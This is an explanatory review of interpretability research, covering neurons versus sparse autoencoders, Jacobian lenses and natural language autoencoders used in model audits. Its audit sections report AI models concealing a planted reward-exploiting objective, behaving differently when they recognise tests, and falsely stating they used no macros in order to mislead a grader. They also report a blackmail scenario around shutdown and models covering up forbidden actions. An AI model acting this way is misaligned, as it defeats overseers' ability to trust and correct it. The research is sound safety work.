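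If a latent passes all these tests, there is good evidence for its role on the kind of prompt tested. The tests do not show that an SAE was needed to find it, since researchers can ablate and patch the model's own neurons in the same way.

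## The model's own neurons as an alternative

An SAE reconstructs a language model's activations with some error, its latents change with the random seed, and the researcher chooses its size. Neurons have none of these problems, because the model itself computes their activations. If people can understand neurons directly, a learned dictionary may add errors without any benefit. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can understand neurons directly, and other researchers spent much of that autumn testing and disputing the claim.

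Being able to choose a dictionary's size can also be an advantage over using neurons, since a model has a fixed number of them. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compares the size to a knob, because a small dictionary gives a coarse view that is easy to understand and a large one shows more detail.

### Why researchers set neurons aside

Two results from 2023 did much to weaken the case for neurons as interpretable units. Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Cammarata, who worked on the OpenAI project that described GPT-2's neurons, recalls that only about 1.7% of them were interpretable by the project's loosest measure.

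*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three objections that turned the field away from neurons. Many neurons fire on inputs that are unrelated to each other. Representations seem to change from layer to layer, which makes it hard to relate a neuron in layer 5 to one in layer 20. And some computations, such as recalling a fact, seem to be spread over many neurons.

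Some of the evidence behind the first objection does not concern MLP neurons. The "neurons" that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied were the 768 coordinates of BERT's sentence vector, and the raw coordinates that SAEs outperformed on SAEBench came from the residual stream. No nonlinear function acts on those coordinates one at a time, so there was little reason to expect each one to have a meaning. The two results from 2023 do concern MLP neurons, but only in a one-layer model and in GPT-2.

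### Cammarata's working hypothesis

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. It accepts that many neurons fire on things that look unrelated, but disputes the usual explanation, superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition.

The best-known examples of polysemantic neurons come from InceptionV1, an old image classifier. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to an MIT Technology Review article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape they share. In another famous example, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Chris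 Olah in 2019, now reports that nothing in the network reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons were then easy to interpret. The retrained networks covered a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the smallest ones covered broader concepts. A small network might have a single neuron for cars, where a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to pack unrelated things together, the smallest networks should have had the most confusing neurons, but they did not.

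The evidence from image models is mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components of AlexNet's activations gave more complete and understandable explanations than its neurons. But AlexNet is older than InceptionV1 and lacks the improvements that Cammarata credits.

For most of the remaining mixtures, Cammarata proposes a process called *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step is reasonable, even though "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy". This process may well explain how the neuron developed. But someone who knows only that it detects "iy" will still fail to predict its activity on "do it yourself", so a description of the neuron has to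 include the later patterns.

### Two poles per neuron

The essay's figures for language models count the two signs of a neuron's activation separately. In many recent models, a neuron reads the residual stream $x$ along two directions, a gate $g$ and an "up" direction $u$. It multiplies the results and adds its output vector $w$ in proportion:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x),\qquad \text{output}=a\,w,\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(s)=\frac{s}{1+e^{-s}}$$

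If the gate reading is 2, SiLU turns it into 1.76. An up reading of 1.5 then gives an activation of 2.64, and an up reading of −1.5 gives −2.64. If the gate reading is −2, SiLU turns it into −0.24, and the same up readings give activations only 0.36 in size. The gate therefore determines whether the neuron has much effect, and the up direction determines whether it adds or subtracts $w$. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides the neuron's *poles*, and they can serve different functions.

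In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, is weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata counts such cases as offshoots and warns against taking any single score too seriously. The estimate would be more informative alongside the share of random directions that pass the same audit, because SAEs for untrained transformers and random directions in BERT also scored well.

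### Sparse activity and testable descriptions

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more exact measurements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in November 2026. Each of the model's layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors.

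They first tested how much of the neurons' activity the model needs. For every token in every layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, it would rise to about 2.06, and the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next tokens would fall by nearly 6%.

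Tigges and colleagues then asked how many different things each neuron does. For a given firing, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, and they grouped firings with similar connections into *modes*. Two unlike texts can activate a neuron for the same reason, so a neuron that fires on varied texts may still have only one mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

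Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each, which had to pass three tests:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers ablated the neuron and put the predicted values in place of the real ones. In the range of strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation could undo 0.008 of that, the predicted values would undo about 0.006.
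- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text is the easiest of the three tests to pass, because even a description that is far too broad can succeed, as the "stop" description did. Simulation is more demanding because a description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token, and the score measures the effect on the model instead of agreement with a label. Synthesis shows that the description has identified what activates the neuron most strongly, but it can't reveal a second function for which the neuron fires more weakly.

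This applies mainly to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their activity or below the 3rd, and that descriptions are also more precise in those ranges. But if features were in superposition across neurons, some might appear as weak activity spread over many neurons, which a cut-off removes. The small rise in loss limits how much such features can matter on average, but they could still matter in rare kinds of text, which hardly affect the average.

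### The Jacobian lens

Tigges and colleagues identified a neuron's role partly from the neurons that use its output. Another way to identify a neuron's role is to translate its output vector into words. The VocabProj method does this by multiplying the vector by the model's final scoring matrix. This assumes that later layers leave the vector unchanged, which works poorly for vectors from early layers.

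The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes the later layers into account. For each layer $\ell$, it measures how a small change to the residual stream $h$ at one token would change the final layer at that token and every later one, and averages the answer:

$$J_\ell=\underset{s\,\ge\,t}{\text{average}}\ \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial h_t}$$

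Here $h_t$ is the residual stream at token $t$ in layer $\ell$, and $f_s$ is the residual stream at token $s$ in the final layer. The average covers such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$, normalises it and applies the model's scoring matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_t)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_t)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and "spider" scores highly when the final activation points along $(0,1)$. If the later layers usually turn $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$, the J-lens would connect the activation $(1,0)$ with spiders, but VocabProj would not.

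The lens is meant to reveal intermediate concepts, those needed to get from a question to its answer. Neuronpedia gives the example of asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. To answer "eight", one first has to think of a spider, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Averaging separates an activation's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one prompt, but it also hides effects that depend on context. If a vector raises a token's score in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero. The basic version handles only concepts that fit into one token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

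The R-lens modifies the original lens by changing how the gradients are computed, to improve readings from early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combine it with another change to make the J++ lens. Some positions in the text have very noisy gradients that spoil the average, so they sort activations into clusters and compute a separate Jacobian for each. They then combine the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. They report that the J++ lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, but describe the result as preliminary.

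### What neurons contribute to the output

Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, used the J-lens to re-examine the three objections. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, so its contribution may be easy to name even when the texts that activate it are hard to describe. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when its activation is negative, in response to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

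In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure measures something different from the 2023 ratings. The "John" neuron responds to both software and scripture, even though its output has one job, so anyone predicting which prompts will activate it still has to account for both subjects. The lens can also miss a second job that no single word expresses, such as tracking the position in a text.

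To address the second objection, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Researchers can therefore compare neurons in different layers without training anything to align them. On the third objection, Shone and Dunlap confirmed that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still see how the model recalls it.

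In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons with other tools on practical tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using their most activating passages, automatic descriptions and J-lens readouts. This method needed no labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Their output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

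Like neurons, SAE latents lost to supervised probes at detection. The steering result for neurons looks better than the one for SAEs on AxBench, where latents were far behind the best trained vector. However, the two comparisons used different tasks, so they can't be used to rank neurons against latents. A clear advantage of neurons is that they don't require training a dictionary.

### Circuits made of neurons

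If neurons are good units, researchers should also be able to build circuits from them. Transluce, an AI research organisation, reported in November 2025 that they can. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and built a tool that uses gradients to trace which neurons cause an output. A circuit of about 100 MLP neurons was enough for the subject–verb agreement test that Marks and colleagues had used for sparse feature circuits.

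Such a circuit avoids two problems of transcoder graphs. It has no error nodes, because nothing is reconstructed. It also can't link "Dallas" directly to "Austin" and skip the steps between, as a cross-layer transcoder can, because each neuron writes only to its own layer's output. But gradients are still estimates that need checking by intervention, and a circuit of neurons does not by itself explain why attention heads attend where they do.

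### More neurons in larger models

Keeping all of a model's predictions intact takes far more neurons than the hundred needed for one grammatical choice. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) showed this with 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study measured how many neurons each model has to keep for each token if loss may rise by at most 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues.

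Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply. The same happened in every family of dense models, which are those without experts:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
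| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the rise comes from depth, since the smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The number per layer still rises about sixfold, from about 780 to about 4,600. Most SAEs use fewer than a few hundred latents per token at a layer. This comparison makes SAEs look better than they should, because they leave part of the activation unexplained, and replacing every layer with their reconstructions does much more damage than 2.9%.

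These counts make it harder to explain everything a model does on a token, even if each neuron has a perfect label. They do not show that single neurons are hard to understand, because a larger model may do more on each token while each step remains understandable.

The study also found that the sparsity figure from Tigges and colleagues depends on which neurons are counted. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one shared expert processes every token, and the ablation removed none of its neurons. Counting them raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

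In mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons can look very selective, with their strongest activations on only a few distinct tokens, because the router limits which tokens the expert receives. If it sends an expert mostly numbers, a neuron there will look like a number detector, regardless of how it would respond to other text. In two such models, sorting the tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did, so much of their apparent selectivity came from how the tokens were sorted. Nobody has yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. The objection also doesn't apply to Cammarata's 90% estimate, which comes from a dense model.

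### Which texts, and how much of the model

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that all these results depend on the texts used. People want interpretability in order to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so a neuron's description should hold on texts unlike those that produced it. The post suggests jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. None of the results above settles that.

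MIT Technology Review collected broader doubts about Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

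Hilton's objection could be right even if Cammarata's percentages are correct. Short labels for the main functions of 90% of neurons do not explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together on a token.

### Superposition in one place and not the other

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that in models near full capacity, the residual stream stores features in overlapping directions but the MLP neurons do not. On this view, both sides could be partly right.

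The triangle of three directions shows how this could work. Three features overlap in its two dimensions, and the three readings after ReLU are neurons, one for each feature. The features are in superposition in the two-dimensional space but not in the neurons. With only two neurons, at least one ReLU would act on a mixture of features and could no longer separate interference from signal.

Linsefors gives four reasons for the view:

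1. Superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference.
2. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In GPT-2 Small, 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each all write to the same 768 numbers, which makes 48 neurons for every dimension.
3. A model could spend some of its capacity on correcting the errors, but this is probably not worth the cost.
4. A method called parameter decomposition found fewer working parts in MLPs than there are neurons.

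*Parameter decomposition* splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, chosen so that most pieces are unnecessary on any given input. The matrix that writes an MLP's output already splits this way, with one piece per neuron. If an MLP performed more operations than it has neurons, a good decomposition should need more pieces than neurons. Goodfire's version, VPD, ended up with fewer live pieces than neurons.

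That supports Linsefors, but a decomposition could also miss pieces that are rarely needed, as SAEs miss rare features. And if there are fewer pieces than neurons, several neurons may often do one job together. A single neuron would then be too small a unit, even though the neurons would not be in superposition.

A toy model had seemed to show superposition in neurons by computing 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes this success to an unintended feature of the set-up, a noisy residual stream that mixed the inputs together. Without the mixing, the model's advantage disappeared. This removes one piece of evidence for superposition in neurons but does not prove that it never occurs.

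In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic still start from the older view that neurons are polysemantic. But their main concern would remain if Linsefors were right, because even perfect units have to pass information through the narrow residual stream. Someone who reads a neuron's connections from the weights will therefore find accidental links among the real ones, as Ameisen and colleagues did with transcoder latents.

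## Feature tools in audits of real models

AI developers now use SAEs and related tools to audit models before release and to investigate unexpected behaviour. Researchers have to confirm each finding independently, for example by looking for the training data that caused the behaviour.

### SAEs in audits

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested auditing methods by giving a model a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using SAEs, searches of the training data and conversations with the model.

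*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers trained the objective into the model. They first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

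In a later experiment, AI agents did the auditing. They could succeed when the SAE's training data included the invented documents, but failed when it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data. In a real audit, the documents that cause a problem may be very rare, and SAEs tend to miss rare features.

The same year, OpenAI researchers used SAEs to study *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They compared the activity of latents in GPT-4o before and after such training. One latent that had become more active seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them. These results are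 good evidence that the latent can control the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses it.

Simpler tools sometimes work as well as SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) discuss Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had also become better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

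### How natural language autoencoders work

An SAE describes an activation with a fixed list of latents, and someone then has to work out what each latent means. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes the activation in ordinary sentences. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study reads a text, and the researcher takes its activation $h$ at one token, scaled to length 1. The layer is usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
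2. The *activation verbalizer*, a copy of the model, receives $h$ in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The *activation reconstructor*, another copy that stops at the layer $h$ came from, reads only $z$ and produces a guess $\hat h$.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer with $-\|h-\hat h\|^2$ and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

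Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes the higher-reward explanations more likely.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they first trained both copies on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. After this training, the copies typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80%.

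### What the training rewards

The reward does not require an explanation to be true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a recipe" for every activation from legal text and "a poem" for every activation from computer code. The reconstructor could learn these mislabelings and reconstruct the activations as well as if the labels were right. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this argument in general terms in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly.

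An explanation can also add true and useful information without increasing the reward. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example with four equally likely activations, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Without an explanation, a reconstructor that guesses $(1,0)$ has squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. An explanation that the activation is horizontal rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining errors for the same guess are 0 and 4, which still average 2.

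Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the meaning of the text rather than its exact wording. This test would not catch the false labels in the example above, because a false label such as "a recipe" keeps the same meaning when it is paraphrased or translated.

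They also ran five tests with known answers, such as classifying the text that an activation came from. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only a little. For example, the classification score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are useful for comparing NLAs but not for showing that NLAs reveal anything beyond what is in the text.

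### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain details that are not in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens more often than claims that appeared once. They advise reading explanations for their themes and confirming anything important by another method.

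Lek and colleagues, who are not at Anthropic, measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the source text:

| Model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Correct classifications | Correct continuation chosen from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
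| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

For the last two columns, another judge received only the explanation. It usually matched the explanation to the right text, even though most of the explanation's claims had no support in that text. This is close to what Šekrst and Geld's argument implies.

Some of the three-quarters of claims counted as unsupported in the first column may still be correct about the model. If a model is planning to end a line with "rabbit" before the word has appeared, a correct report of that plan would count as unsupported. But many of the unsupported claims are not of this kind. For a text that gave a man's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation gave three other names.

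The two groups disagree about whether training makes NLA explanations less truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They also cite an experiment in which NLAs that started from different descriptions reconstructed about equally well, but some gave less plausible explanations than others. Neither group's results suggest that better reconstruction indicates more truthful explanations.

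Two changes to training offer partial remedies. Lek and colleagues made the reward depend on the whole range of activations an explanation allows, which limited the growth in unsupported claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage of training in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This improved accuracy substantially, but using the judge throughout training made the explanations vague. Such a judge can also check only claims about the text, while auditors mostly want to know about the model.

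### Findings in Claude models

The best-supported NLA finding concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation it switched to Russian. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the switch and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples, which are evidence that does not depend on trusting the NLA.

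In the same audit, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a code execution tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. Attribution graphs supported this, as latents for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the question. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone, but the graphs, as described, do not test that interpretation.

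Other findings have less support. During training, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, used a macro in a task that forbade macros and added a line of code stating that it had used none. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader. To study such reasoning, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This increased odd answers more than steering with a random vector did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the vector probably changed something about how the model represented the reward. But the original behaviour was fragile and could not be reproduced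 through Anthropic's public interface, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether the explanations of the macro were right.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the test reveals little about how it will behave in use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for suspicion that Opus 4.6 did not express. They generated explanations for 50 random tokens from each response, and counted the response as test-aware if a grader model found awareness of being tested in any of the explanations.

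By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never expressed it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The low figure for ordinary conversations matters because, over 50 explanations, even a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would cause the method to wrongly flag about 5% of responses.

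Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should:

- Steering the model towards awareness of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.
- Rewriting prompts to look more like real use lowered the measure or left it the same on all 11 evaluations, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

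Together with the comparison between tests and real use, this is fairly good evidence that the measure tracks something related to recognising a test. But 26% is not an estimate of how often the model believes it is being tested, because the percentage depends on the number of tokens sampled, and an explanation that names SWE-bench may only mean that the model recognised a familiar format.

### The hidden objective again

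Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model with the planted objective. They built an auditing agent from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varied its tools. The NLA and the SAE were both trained on general text that did not include the invented study. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA and no access to the model's training data found the objective in 12 to 15% of attempts. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models.

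The NLA had some advantages that it might not have in other audits. The researchers placed it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs at a later layer, where auditors would normally put them, mentioned particular biases but not the reward model. The researchers also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules had undervalued it.

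The source of the explanations is also in some doubt. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the invented study. It might have detected chocolate in the activation and supplied the connection to reward models from its own training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as bringing out the model's hidden knowledge. The distinction matters little to the auditor, since the conclusion was correct, but it weakens the claim that the information was in that activation.

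When agents could search only the documents from the model's first stage of training, a plain text search worked well and the NLA did not help. Agents also did not find significantly more odd habits with NLAs.

### Hidden knowledge and causes of behaviour

Other tests suggest that NLAs are better at revealing what a model knows than why it acts. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to know a secret word but not reveal it. They took the difference between each trained model's activations and the original model's, and the NLA explanations of that difference revealed the word for most of the models. This result independently supports NLAs on a task with a known answer, though a single word that training recently added may be easy to find.

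Bazzani and Mossing, whose work is linked to Anthropic, tested for information in a model's activations that the model cannot report. Qwen3-8B predicted when a book was written, or a writer's age or native language, more accurately from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B with either input. An auditor with access to a stronger model might therefore learn more from that model than from an NLA.

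They also tested whether explanations could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and changes to the method did not help. Two other scores rose early and then fell while reconstruction kept improving.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested causes more broadly, by a standard close to the one testingthewaters proposed. They collected unexpected behaviours from realistic conversations and measured how edits to the prompt changed them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30.

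An AI agent then had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. It saw the conversation and could use an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). The agent predicted no better with any of these tools than it did from the conversation alone. The result held for two target models and for agents from three companies. Three of the researchers had helped to develop NLAs, so they had little reason to make the tools look bad.

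The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour. But among edits that changed the behaviour, NLA explanations described that part of the prompt as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The agent could not steer or patch the model, since that would have been close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. The result is therefore evidence against reading activations as a way to find causes, but it does not show how well interventions on latents would work.

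### How often the tools miss something

A successful case study shows that a tool can find a problem, but not how many problems it missed. If auditors confirm eight findings, the model may have had only those eight problems or many more. Published cases also overrepresent successes, because auditors rarely publish searches that find nothing.

Researchers can estimate how often audits miss a problem only when they already know what the problem is. In the auditing benchmark, agents with an NLA but no training data failed to find the planted objective in at least 85% of attempts. That rate applies to one objective and one kind of agent, and a problem that arises naturally could be easier or harder to find.

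The NLA failed more clearly in one test for awareness, in which Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and has a chance to blackmail him. The NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. Sampling is part of the reason, since 50 random tokens will miss suspicion about 60% of the time if it is detectable at 1% of tokens. But explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it either, so more samples might not have been enough.

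The sampling problem is hard to avoid because each explanation runs to hundreds of tokens. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover a whole transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a stretch of text and explaining the average. This helped them detect made-up information that ran through a whole passage, but it made a secret word harder to recover, because the word was detectable mainly at one point. A verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, and nobody knows how common this is.

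### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it calls *pragmatic interpretability*. The team now picks a safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda and colleagues write that progress on full reverse-engineering had disappointed them and that they want results within about ten years. They add that models now show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they are being tested, and that many existing techniques struggle with long chains of reasoning and complex environments.

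Some of these reasons do concern the quality of features. The team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and says this taught it little about what SAEs were good for. It learned more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where SAE probes performed worse than ordinary ones. Nanda and colleagues still call SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody thought to look for. They gave SAE research a lower priority because it did not seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort, but they do not rule out that more ambitious work could succeed.

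Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

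Lindsey's reasons include new demands on the team. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

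These are reasons to work on urgent problems, and they would apply even if SAE latents matched a model's features perfectly. A laboratory's continued use of a tool also doesn't mean that the tool's output is faithful. Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview while warning that the explanations can be wrong.
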